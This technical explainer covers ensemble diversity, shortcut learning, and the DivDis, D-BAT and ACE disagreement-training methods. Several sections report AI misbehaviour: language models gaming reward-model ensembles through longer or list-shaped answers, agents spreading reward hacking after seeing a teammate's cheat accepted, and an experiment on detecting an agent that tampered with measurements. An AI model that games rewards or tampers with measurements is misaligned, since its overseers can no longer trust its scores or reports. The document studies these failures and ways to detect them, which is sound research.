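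### Averaging different shortcuts

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that an ensemble can become more robust even if all its members rely on shortcuts, provided that they rely on different ones. On their view, a population can be useful without containing the intended solution, which has seemed necessary so far.

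Their example has three classes. In the training photographs, cows have spotted coats and stand on grass, camels have brown coats and stand on sand, and dogs have black coats and stand on floors. One network uses the animal's shape and the background, and another uses its shape and its coat. Given a brown dog on grass, the first network scores dog at 0.4, cow at 0.6 and camel at 0. The second scores dog at 0.4, cow at 0 and camel at 0.6. Both are wrong, but their average is 0.4 for dog and 0.3 for each of the others, so the ensemble is right. This works because shape favours dog in both networks, while the background favours cow in the first and the coat favours camel in the second.

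A vote count shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a network has learned two reliable cues, which always favour the right class, and three shortcuts, and each of the five counts as one vote. In the new conditions, each shortcut breaks with probability 0.9 and then favours one of the three classes at random, so it favours any particular wrong class with probability 0.3.

- All three shortcuts favour the same wrong class with probability 2 × 0.3³ = 5.4 per cent. The network then gets the answer wrong by three votes to two.
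- Two shortcuts favour one wrong class and the third favours the other with probability 6 × 0.3³ = 16.2 per cent. The right class then ties with a wrong one at two votes each, and the network loses half of these ties, or 8.1 per cent.

The network is right in the remaining 86.5 per cent of cases. If a second network of the same kind is added and shares no cues with the first, the right class starts with four votes, so a wrong class needs at least five of the six shortcuts to win outright. Counting ties as before, accuracy rises to 97.3 per cent. The simulations by Lin and colleagues gave 86.6 per cent for one network and 97.4 per cent for two.

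They also tested the idea on trained networks, using images of handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches. In training, the colour of every patch matched the digit perfectly. At test time, each patch independently lost this link with probability 0.7 and took one of ten colours at random. In a second dataset all 32 patches had the same colour, so there was only one shortcut to learn. The networks in each ensemble differed only in their starting weights.

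| Networks in the ensemble | Accuracy with 32 shortcuts | Accuracy with one shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 37.4% |
| 2 | 78.9% | 37.3% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 37.4% |
| 8 | 85.6% | 37.3% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 37.4% |

With 32 shortcuts, each network learned to use its own subset of the patches. The researchers checked this by blacking out patches and watching how the predictions changed. The vote count explains why averaging then helped.

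The column for one shortcut is the clearest evidence for premise 2. The colour matches the digit in 37 per cent of that column's test images, because it is still linked to the digit in 30 per cent and matches by chance in another 7 per cent. A network that used only the colour would score 37 per cent, and every ensemble scored almost exactly that. All the networks had learned the same shortcut, so averaging 16 of them did not improve accuracy.

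WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of CLIP with those of a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet, also provides evidence from ordinary photographs. Across five test sets that differ from ImageNet, for example by using sketches or unusual viewpoints, the original CLIP averaged 58.1 per cent accuracy, the fine-tuned copy 53.8 per cent and the combined model 63.0 per cent. The combined model was right on many images that both of the others got wrong. Lin and colleagues raised its average to 64.9 per cent by making the fine-tuned copy less overconfident, since a network with much larger scores can outweigh the other even when it is wrong.

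The argument is sound if shortcuts break independently, but in practice they may break together. A new hospital can have different scanners, X-ray markings and mix of patients, and the broken cues may all favour the same wrong diagnosis. Lin and colleagues accept that an ensemble may still fail in the worst case, because their result concerns average accuracy over many possible changes. Even with averaging, the designers still lack a model that uses only the intended cue, and they don't know which cues the ensemble's members use.

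### When pushing networks apart lowers accuracy

Since different errors help an ensemble, one might try rewarding its members for differing. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* with 574 ensembles of three or four networks each. They added a term to the training objective that either rewarded or penalised differences between the members' predictions on the labelled training data, and compared four versions of it.

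The effect of rewarding diversity depended on the size of the networks. It improved 73 per cent of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61 per cent worse and had no statistically significant effect on another 29 per cent. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three networks scored 71.5 per cent with ordinary training, 71.1 per cent with a moderate reward for diversity and 70.2 per cent with a strong one. Penalising diversity did little harm to large networks, since 74 per cent of 149 ensembles did as well as before or better.

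Abe and colleagues attribute this to large networks being right about most inputs and nearly certain of their answers. Suppose three members of an ensemble each give a photograph of a cow a 0.99 probability of being a cow. They can differ more only if one becomes less accurate. If one drops to 0.6, the average drops to 0.86. The reward for diversity would do no harm if it affected only the photographs that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, but training cannot identify those photographs in advance. Small networks make more mistakes and are less certain, so diversity can help them more.

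Mixing architectures, for instance, can also add variety without this penalty. Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 ensembles from existing networks and found that mixed ensembles did slightly better than uniform ones with equally accurate members. Choosing more accurate members helped far more, even though those members made very similar predictions.

Most of these results concern accuracy on familiar data. The researchers saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10.1, a set of newly collected images that closely follows an older benchmark, but a shortcut would probably still work there. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether diversity helps when a shortcut fails. They do show that pushing models to differ on labelled training data works poorly. The 2ε bound implies that two accurate models can almost never differ on that data, so the pressure mostly creates errors. Abe and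 colleagues found no published case that contradicts their result for large networks, except where a method used additional training data.

### Ensembles of reward models

A shared shortcut does more damage when another system's training rewards exploiting it. This happens when developers train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of responses to predict which one they would prefer. If the reward model has learned to favour length, the language model learns to write longer responses. The score can then keep rising while the true quality of the responses falls, which is called overoptimisation.

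Combining several reward models might correct the mistakes of individual ones. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a simulation. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judges and labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on its labels. Each ensemble had five of these smaller models, all started from the same pretrained model. They differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. In some experiments the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

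They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four models give a bad response a score of 2 and the fifth gives it −3. The mean is 1, the lowest score is −3, and the mean minus half the variance is 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1. Under the two cautious rules, one low score is enough to make the result negative. But if all five models give the bad response a 2, every rule returns 2.

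In one set of experiments, the language model wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and the ensemble picked the one with the highest score. The large reward model rated the ensemble's choice about 30 per cent higher than a single small model's choice, and about 75 per cent higher when the labels were noisy. The cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. In another set, where the language model was trained by reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the quality of the responses.

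Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using comparisons made by people. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which also determined the text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. These reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time, both on summaries of Reddit posts and on a helpful assistant's replies.

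This let the researchers compare ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning with ensembles whose members also differed in pretraining. They used the largest reward models to choose among several candidate summaries of Reddit posts, then used a still larger reward model to judge how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 87.3 per cent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90 per cent for one with separate pretraining. As with BERT, separate pretraining produced more useful variety than changing only the fine-tuning seed.

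None of this removed the shortcuts that all the reward models shared. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning against the most diverse ensembles and found five such shortcuts across three tasks.

- The assistant came to put about half its answers in the form of lists. Only about 8 per cent of the responses in the human comparisons had that form, and people had preferred and rejected them about equally often.
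- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long.
- Those summaries also copied passages from the original that were about twice as long.
- Summaries of news articles, which the researchers trained for factual accuracy, became shorter.
- The news summaries also left out more of the numbers.

The ensemble did not flag these changes, because its members all scored them as improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles express uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but not far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward responses that are far from that data.

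The two studies' results differ partly because they define the truth in different ways. The simulation by Coste and colleagues uses another reward model's scores as the truth. If that model also rewards lists or long answers, producing them counts as a success. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a sign of this problem in their own work. Their first judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, and it detected less reward hacking than a separate language model that had not seen those comparisons.

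Later work has mostly focused on making ensembles more efficient or using their disagreement in new ways. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single reward model with three output heads, which reduced overoptimisation compared with an ordinary reward model. The heads share every layer below them, so they are even less able than separate networks to learn different cues.

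In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) trained agents with an ensemble of networks that estimate future reward. The method gives less weight to a reward when these networks disagree, or when simulated human annotators do. In simple grid worlds it reduced incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent. It relies on the explicit assumption that the error in the reward is no larger than some increasing function of the disagreement. The lists are a counterexample to the idea that low disagreement means low error, because the reward models agreed about them and were wrong. The grid-world result shows that disagreement can help when the assumption holds, but not how often it holds for a large language model.

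### Language models from different developers

Reward models with a common origin may be an unfair test, but commercial language models also often make the same errors, even though they come from separate companies that choose their own data, architectures and training methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

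Models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Its measure of similarity corrects for chance agreement and, unlike kappa, accounts for which wrong answers the models give and the probabilities they assign to them. The study also found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, so a judge from another company is not necessarily an independent check.

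Models can make the same errors without sharing a shortcut. Some benchmark questions have a wrong answer in the key, so good models that agree on the right answer are all marked wrong. McCoy and colleagues found that all 100 of their runs failed on the same 526 sentence pairs, some of which arguably had incorrect labels. A question may also have one wrong answer that tempts both people and models. Even so, agreement among several models from different developers is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent opinions.

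### Agents that influence one another

The members of a deep ensemble never see one another's answers, so they keep whatever variety they have at the end of training, but language models that work together as agents see what the others have done. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (November 2026) reports that among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

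A team of agents can therefore start out varied and lose that variety once its members interact. Tests of each agent alone would not reveal this. Developers who want agents to check one another's work have a reason to collect each agent's judgement before it sees what the others did.

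## How models are trained to disagree

Separately trained networks tend to learn the same shortcut, and rewarding them for differing on labelled training data mostly makes them less accurate. Disagreement training therefore applies its pressure where it does not conflict with the labels. The methods share one basic form:

total loss = error on source data + weight × similarity between members.

The methods differ in how they define similarity and which data they use to measure it. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE compare the members' answers on unlabelled images, usually from the target data. An earlier method compares the members' gradients instead, so it can work with source data alone.

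### Penalising aligned gradients

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained many classifiers together and penalised each pair for being sensitive to the same features. A shared encoder with fixed weights first turns each image into a list of numbers, h. The classifiers g₁, g₂ and so on all take h as their input. For one pair of classifiers and one image, the penalty is

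δ = ∇g₁*(h) · ∇g₂*(h).

Here g₁* is the first classifier's highest class score, and g₂* is the second's. The gradient ∇ lists how fast each score changes with each number in h. The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. Training minimises the classifiers' ordinary errors on source data plus a weight λ times the sum of these penalties over all pairs of classifiers.

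Suppose h has only two numbers, the first encoding the animal and the second the background. One classifier uses only the background and has the gradient (0, 3). If a second classifier also uses only the background, with gradient (0, 2), the penalty is 0 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 6. If the second classifier uses both cues, with gradient (2, 1), the penalty is 3. If it uses only the animal, with gradient (2, 0), the penalty is zero.

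A small change v in h changes each classifier's score by approximately the dot product of v and that classifier's gradient. If the entries of v are random and independent, each with variance σ², the covariance between the changes in the two scores is σ²δ. A penalty of zero (δ = 0) therefore means that small random changes to h produce uncorrelated changes in the two scores. Comparing the encoder's activations could not provide a similar test, because every classifier receives the same h.

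*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) points out that if simplicity bias has already made the shared encoder discard a cue, no classifier built on that encoder can recover it. The paper also notes that networks can have perpendicular gradients in many ways while encoding the same information. For example, two classifiers that both rely on the background might use different parts of a pasture. This may be why the original experiments used up to 96 classifiers.

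The larger the images, the more easily gradients with respect to pixels can be nearly perpendicular without reflecting different cues. Two random directions in a space with d dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.06 for the 256 pixels of a 16-by-16 image and 0.03 for the 1,024 pixels of a 32-by-32 image. Lee and colleagues found that the method stopped discovering the harder cues when they doubled the width and height of the images from 16 to 32 pixels, and they suggest the number of input dimensions as the likely reason.

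### DivDis: making answers independent

Lee and colleagues proposed DivDis (Diversify and Disambiguate), which puts several heads on one shared network and compares their answers on target data. Unlike the fixed encoder in the gradient method, the shared network keeps learning, so training the heads to disagree can also change which cues the network encodes.

Each training step uses a batch of labelled source photographs and a batch of unlabelled target photographs. The loss is

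Σ X(i) + λ₁ Σ M(i, j) + λ₂ Σ R(i),

where the first and last sums run over the heads and the middle one over pairs of heads. The terms are:

- X(i), the cross-entropy of head i on the source photographs;
- M(i, j), the mutual information between the answers of heads i and j on the target photographs;
- R(i), a penalty on head i for giving the labels in unexpected proportions across the target photographs.

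The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two terms. Lee and colleagues set both to 10 in several experiments.

To estimate M for two heads, the program makes a two-by-two table for each target photograph. If head 1 gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 and head 2 gives it 0.2, the entry for both answering "cow" is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The program fills in the other three entries in the same way and averages the tables over the batch. It then compares this average with the table that two independent heads would produce if they gave each answer as often as these heads do.

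The tables below show three possible averages. In each case, both heads answer "cow" half the time.

Independent heads:

| | Head 2: cow | Head 2: camel |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1: cow | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Head 1: camel | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Full agreement:

| | Head 2: cow | Head 2: camel |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1: cow | 1/2 | 0 |
| Head 1: camel | 0 | 1/2 |

Full opposition:

| | Head 2: cow | Head 2: camel |
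|---|---|---|
| Head 1: cow | 0 | 1/2 |
| Head 1: camel | 1/2 | 0 |

If the two heads' answers were independent, every entry would be 1/4, because each row and column adds up to 1/2. An entry p contributes p × ln(p ÷ 1/4) to the mutual information, and an empty entry contributes nothing. In the first table, every logarithm is ln 1 = 0, so the mutual information is 0. In the other tables, two entries each contribute ½ × ln 2, so the total is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training uses natural logarithms; in base 2, the same total is 1 bit. Two heads that start out in agreement can therefore lower the penalty by disagreeing more often until their answers are independent, after which more disagreement raises it.

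Mutual information depends on the pattern of the heads' answers across a batch. With a single photograph, the averaged table matches the table for independent heads, so the penalty is zero whatever the heads answer. Pagliardini and colleagues consider this reliance on batches a practical disadvantage, because a good estimate needs a large share of the data.

The term R(i) discourages a head from giving the same answer for every target photograph. A head that always answers "cow" on the target set has zero mutual information with every other head, because a constant answer reveals nothing about the other heads' answers. It could still fit the source data if it learned to recognise which photographs came from the target set. R(i) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the head's overall answers on the target set and the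 expected proportions. If the expected proportions are half cows and half camels, R(i) is 0 for a head that answers "cow" half the time, 0.37 for one that does so 90 per cent of the time, and 0.69 for one that always does. Lee and colleagues suggest using the label proportions of the source data when the target proportions are probably similar. They treat the term as optional and found that the method was not very sensitive to the proportions chosen.

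When two heads were trained on a toy problem with points on a plane, the source error fell first, and at that stage both heads resembled the solution from standard training. The mutual information fell only afterward, as the heads separated and began to depend on different coordinates.

With more than two heads, DivDis averages the mutual information over all pairs of heads. The number of heads limits how many cues they can represent separately. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with collages of four small images, each enough to predict the label, two heads did worse than four at recovering the separate cues. A user facing an unknown shortcut would have to guess how many heads to train.

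### D-BAT: training one model after another

Pagliardini and colleagues call their method D-BAT, for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training. It trains separate networks in sequence. The first network, h₁, learns from the source data by standard training, so it will probably use the easiest cue. The second network, h₂, must fit the same source data while disagreeing with h₁ on other images. Its loss is

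error of h₂ on source data + α × average of A on the disagreement data,

where α sets how strongly the method discourages agreement. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to class 1 for one image, then

A = −ln [p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂].

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the networks would give different answers if each picked its answer at random according to its own probabilities.

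Suppose h₁ gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 for some target image.

- If h₂ gives it 0.8, the probability of disagreement is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and the loss is −ln 0.26 = 1.35.
- If h₂ gives it 0.2, the probability of disagreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the loss is −ln 0.74 = 0.30.

So h₂ can reduce the loss by moving towards the opposite of h₁'s answer. If h₁ were completely unsure and gave 0.5, the probability of disagreement would be 0.5 whatever h₂ answered. The push to disagree therefore comes from images on which h₁ is fairly certain.

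A worst-case argument motivates this loss. It rests on the assumption that at least one rule is right on both the source and the target data. Because that rule fits the source data, the first network's error on the target data cannot be larger than its disagreement there with the source-fitting rule that differs from it most. Training h₂ is a search for that rule. If the search succeeds and h₂ differs from h₁ on 40 per cent of target photographs, h₁ could be wrong on at most 40 per cent of them.

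The researchers found that training both networks at once was unstable. Joint training could also lose the simplest solution, because each network moved away from the other and both became more complex than necessary. The simplest solution may be the intended one, so they prefer to learn it first and keep it. D-BAT trains a third network to disagree with both earlier ones and averages the two penalties.

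When there are more than two classes, the method groups them into two. If the new network's top answer for a photograph is "camel", the method adds up the probabilities of all other classes to get the probability of "not camel", then applies the same formula.

The choice of α matters because the disagreement data often contain ordinary photographs. If one shows a cow on grass, A pushes h₂ towards "camel", while the labelled source photographs push it towards "cow". Pagliardini and colleagues used values of α from 1 down to one millionth. They needed smaller values when the disagreement data resembled the source data. Larger networks also needed smaller values, because they can more easily learn to disagree on the disagreement images without using a different cue on the source data.

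### ACE: disagreeing only on selected images

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) uses the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). ACE finds the target images on which the heads already differ most and trains the heads to differ more confidently on those, rather than on every target image.

With two heads and two classes, there are two disagreement groups. In one, head 1 answers "cow" and head 2 answers "camel", and in the other they answer the opposite way round. The user supplies a lower bound on the mix rate. Training then repeats these steps:

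1. For each target photograph, compute the probability that it belongs to each group. If p₁ and p₂ are the heads' probabilities for "cow", these are p₁(1 − p₂) for cow–camel and (1 − p₁)p₂ for camel–cow.
2. Rank the photographs by these probabilities and select the top k for each group.
3. Treat the group's answers as if they were labels. For a photograph in the cow–camel group, train head 1 to answer "cow" and head 2 to answer "camel".

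If there are 100 target photographs and the assumed mix rate is at least 0.2, at least 20 photographs should separate the cues. By default, ACE divides these evenly, so k is 10 for each group. The other 80 photographs add nothing to the disagreement loss, which is

(1/k) Σ [−ln p₁ − ln(1 − p₂)] + (1/k) Σ [−ln(1 − p₁) − ln p₂].

The first sum runs over the ten photographs selected for the cow–camel group, and the second over the ten selected for the camel–cow group. ACE adds this term to the ordinary cross-entropy of both heads on the source data.

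Suppose head 1 gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a cow in the desert, and head 2 gives it 0.4. The photograph's probability for the cow–camel group is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so it may well be in the top ten. If it is, its loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.6 = 0.62, and lowering head 2's probability from 0.4 to 0.1 would reduce this to 0.21. If both heads label a cow on grass "cow" with probability 0.99, its probability is only 0.0099 for either group in which the heads disagree. ACE won't select that photograph as long as enough others have higher probabilities.

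The loss is low only if both heads are confident. DivDis doesn't require confidence, because two heads that give every target photograph even odds also have zero mutual information. Daniels and colleagues argue that confidence pushes each head's decision boundary into gaps between clusters of images. This makes the heads more likely to learn recognisable concepts instead of mixtures, assuming that human concepts also divide at such gaps.

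A model that trains on its own predictions can reinforce its early mistakes. ACE therefore starts with a lower bound of zero and raises it steadily to the chosen value, so the heads at first train only on the photographs where they differ most. It repeats the selection for every batch. The heads train towards fixed answers rather than each other's changing probabilities, so they can train at the same time without the instability that led Pagliardini and colleagues to train networks one at a time.

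The two groups are often unequal in size. In a version of the Waterbirds dataset, which shows birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, one group makes up 40 per cent of the target data and the other 10 per cent. For such cases, ACE has a variant that ranks all combinations of photograph and group together. In the earlier example, it would select the top 20 overall, regardless of how many came from each group. The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of heads, since n heads give 2ⁿ − 2 groups. Four heads would give 14 groups, although the experiments used only two heads.

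### The mix rate each method assumes

Each agreement penalty has a minimum value. If the animal and background classifiers do not reach that minimum, training can lower the penalty by moving away from them. Whether they reach it depends on the mix rate.

DivDis's penalty is lowest when the answers are independent. If cows and camels are equally common and so are grass and sand, independent answers differ half the time, a mix rate of 50 per cent. If 80 per cent of target photographs show cows and 80 per cent show grass, independence requires a mix rate of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent. D-BAT's penalty is lowest when the networks disagree about every image, a mix rate of 100 per cent. ACE needs only a mix rate at or above the chosen lower bound, with enough photographs in each group. Daniels and colleagues prove these conditions for two classifiers.

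The table shows the penalty for the correct pair, an animal classifier and a background classifier, at three mix rates. It assumes that both classifiers are 99 per cent certain of every answer, that the two classes and the two backgrounds are equally common, and that ACE uses a lower bound of 20 per cent. The numbers can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Method | Mix rate 10% | Mix rate 50% | Mix rate 100% |
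|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 0.33 | 0 | 0.60 |
| D-BAT | 3.53 | 1.97 | 0.02 |
| ACE | 4.64 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

ACE's penalty is high at a mix rate of 10 per cent because only five photographs in each group of ten are suitable, and ACE also trains the heads to disagree about the other five, which are ordinary. D-BAT's penalty is high at 10 and 50 per cent because the classifiers agree about all the ordinary photographs. A small α reduces the harm but also weakens the pressure to find another cue.

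This explains a dispute between Lee and colleagues, who invented DivDis, and Pagliardini and colleagues, who invented D-BAT. Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information is, in theory, the wrong measure of diversity. Their evidence is a toy problem in which the source points lie in two opposite quadrants of a square and the disagreement points lie only in the other two. A horizontal and a vertical boundary both fit the source points but give opposite answers at every disagreement point, so minimising mutual information favours a pair with a diagonal boundary instead. But the mix rate in this problem is 100 per cent. In Lee and colleagues' version, the target points cover all four quadrants, so the mix rate is 50 per cent and the horizontal and vertical boundaries have zero mutual information. Each method works in the version that matches its assumption.

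In real data, the mix rate may be low and the disagreements one-sided. Lee and colleagues describe chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain. Suppose that in the source data every collapsed lung has a drain and no healthy lung does, while the target patients have not yet been treated. The drain detector then classifies every target patient as healthy. If 5 per cent of them have a collapsed lung, the mix rate is 5 per cent, and all the disagreements are in one group. D-BAT would train the models to disagree far too much. With DivDis, if both heads detect the drain, their answers on the target patients never vary, so their mutual information is already zero and minimizing it does not push either head to find another cue. Splitting ACE's selection evenly between the groups would also be wrong,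 but a user who knew the disagreements were one-sided could keep only one group. Daniels and colleagues did this in an experiment on detecting when an AI agent had tampered with measurements.

The mix rate is usually unknown in advance. Daniels and colleagues propose training ACE with several lower bounds on the mix rate and comparing the loss on held-out source and target data. This comparison needs no target labels. The loss should stay low until the bound exceeds the true mix rate and then rise, as it does in the table. They select the highest bound that does not cause a large rise. The procedure requires many training runs, and they set the threshold for a large rise using information about the true mix rate, which a user would not have.

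### Disagreement data without target data

Developers may have no images from the conditions in which people will use a model, so Pagliardini and colleagues also tested D-BAT with substitutes. In one task, the source images paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or a truck. The disagreement data paired digits with frogs, cats and other things instead. Even without cars or trucks, such images can help if they separate the digit from whatever visual features distinguish the two vehicles. In a cancer detection task, the substitutes were unlabelled images from a hospital that was in neither the source data nor the final test.

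They also tried creating disagreement data by slightly changing source examples until two models disagreed. This worked for points on a plane but not for images. Deep networks are so sensitive to tiny pixel changes that one with no meaning to a person usually makes them disagree.

Blurring is another way to make new images from the source data. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) gives each training image a 30 per cent chance of being blurred. All heads learn the correct labels for the clean images, while the training encourages them to disagree about the blurred ones, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the same difference of entropies that researchers use to estimate an ensemble's uncertainty. The method is designed for recognising unfamiliar inputs and is less suited to separating cues, because a blurred image of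 a cow on grass still shows the two together.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) presents DiffDiv, a method that uses a diffusion model to generate images that break the usual pairing. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into images by removing the noise in small steps. The researchers train theirs on the source images, in which all the cues go together. If they stop the training at the right time, some of the generated images combine the cues in new ways. In the running example, the model might produce a cow on sand even though its training images included none.

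The researchers observed three stages while training a model to generate images of simple coloured shapes. At first it produced many unfamiliar images, but they did not look like the source data. Then its images became more realistic but included fewer new combinations. Finally it reproduced the source data almost perfectly, and new combinations became rare. The researchers counted these combinations using a nearly perfect classifier trained on images with every combination, which someone facing an unknown shortcut would not have. For the main comparison, they chose when to stop training based on how diverse the resulting ensembles were.

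The ensemble's loss is the cross-entropy on real images plus a weight γ times a diversity term on 3,000 synthetic images. They tested five versions of this term:

- the absolute distance of each model's output from the ensemble's average;
- the squared distance from that average, which is the ambiguity of Krogh and Vedelsby;
- the cross-entropy between one model's probabilities and another's top answer;
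- the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' probabilities;
- the mutual information from DivDis.

Training increases the first four and decreases the last one. None of them needs labels, so any of them can use the synthetic images, even though nobody has specified whether a generated cow on sand should count as a cow.

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, use no extra images at all. They apply D-BAT's agreement penalty to the training set itself, mainly to examples that the ensemble finds hard. If c is the ensemble's cross-entropy on one example and m is the mean of c over the batch, the example's weight is

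w = c / m².

Suppose the losses c in a batch of four are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6. Their mean m is 0.5, so the weights c/m² are 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 6.4, and the last example gets most of the pressure to disagree. Early in training, the losses might all be ten times as large. The weights would then be a tenth as large, because c rises tenfold and m² rises a hundredfold. This keeps the pressure low until the ensemble is accurate enough for its errors to show which examples are hard.

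The full loss is the members' average cross-entropy plus λ times the weighted agreement penalty, averaged over examples and pairs of members. Training treats w as a constant when computing gradients, so the members cannot reduce the penalty by changing w. An ensemble of 50 has 1,225 pairs, so each batch uses only one random pair to save computing. The members also share a frozen pretrained network and differ only in their last two layers. They cannot use a cue that the frozen layers have discarded, as with the fixed encoder in the gradient method.

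Hard examples can expose a shortcut only if the training data contains exceptions to it. If a few photographs show cows on sand, a classifier that relies on the background gets them wrong, so they receive large weights. Disagreement about them can then favour a member that relies on the animal. But if the spurious correlation is complete, the training set has no such photographs, and the hard examples may just be blurred or mislabelled. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that concentrating on difficult examples either gave the same solutions as random ensembles or ran into spurious correlations. It also describes using a measure of similarity between models directly as a diversity loss, but its diversity losses did not appear to help language models.

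## What the out-of-distribution benchmarks show

Training models to disagree protects against a shortcut only if one of them still gives the right answers when the shortcut fails. Researchers test this on out-of-distribution benchmarks, whose test examples come from different conditions than the labelled training examples. The scores are easy to misread because methods use different amounts of information about the test conditions. Some train on unlabelled images from those conditions, and some also use a few labels. Other results depend on an "oracle", which uses the test answers to pick the best model.

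### The benchmarks and their shortcuts

| Benchmark | Task | Shortcut or change | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Water or land in the background | Researchers pasted birds onto scenes |
| CelebA | Usually, tell whether a celebrity is blond | Gender | Occurs in the photographs |
| MultiNLI | Tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Words such as "never", which go with contradiction | Occurs in the sentences |
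| MNIST-CIFAR | Tell cars from trucks | A handwritten digit stacked with the photograph | Researchers paired the images |
| Camelyon17 | Find tumours in lymph node tissue | A new hospital | Occurs in the images |
| Office-Home | Recognise 65 kinds of everyday item | A new style, such as photographs after clip art | Occurs in the images |
| ImageNet-A, -R and -C | Recognise many kinds of object | Unusual photographs, artworks and digital corruption | Mixed |

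Only the first four have an identifiable shortcut. The others change the surroundings or the style, and a model may fail on them for many reasons. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe how a change of hospital could involve a shortcut. Tissue images from one Camelyon17 hospital look pink, while those from another look more purple. If one hospital mostly screened healthy people and the other mostly treated cancer, colour would predict the diagnosis.

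Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI normally contain exceptions to the shortcut. Lee and colleagues made harder versions by deleting these exceptions from the source data, so the shortcut always predicts the correct label there.

### When the shortcut is always right in training

The original evidence for disagreement training comes from this harder version of Waterbirds. Lee and colleagues compared several methods, each with two heads or members. Worst-group accuracy was 34.8 per cent for a plain ensemble, 33.4 per cent for the method that penalises aligned gradients, and 82.4 per cent for DivDis.

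DivDis had extra information from unlabelled target photographs during training and from 16 target labels for choosing the better head. The labels explain little of its lead, because the plain ensemble scored only 36.0 per cent when the researchers chose its better member the same way. The gradient method had no target photographs and only two members, far fewer than the 96 its inventors sometimes used.

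The next table gives worst-group accuracy on six tasks with complete correlation. Group DRO is an older method that concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss.

| Intended cue | Shortcut | Standard training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of bird | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractiveness | Smile | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
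| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| Relation between sentences | Negation words | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis won five of the six comparisons, but on wavy hair it did worse than standard training. The comparison with Group DRO also favours DivDis, because Group DRO doesn't use unlabelled target data and needs source examples that break the shortcut. A single standard network scored 7.0 per cent and the plain ensemble 34.8 per cent, a gap so large that the two experiments probably differed in more than the number of networks.

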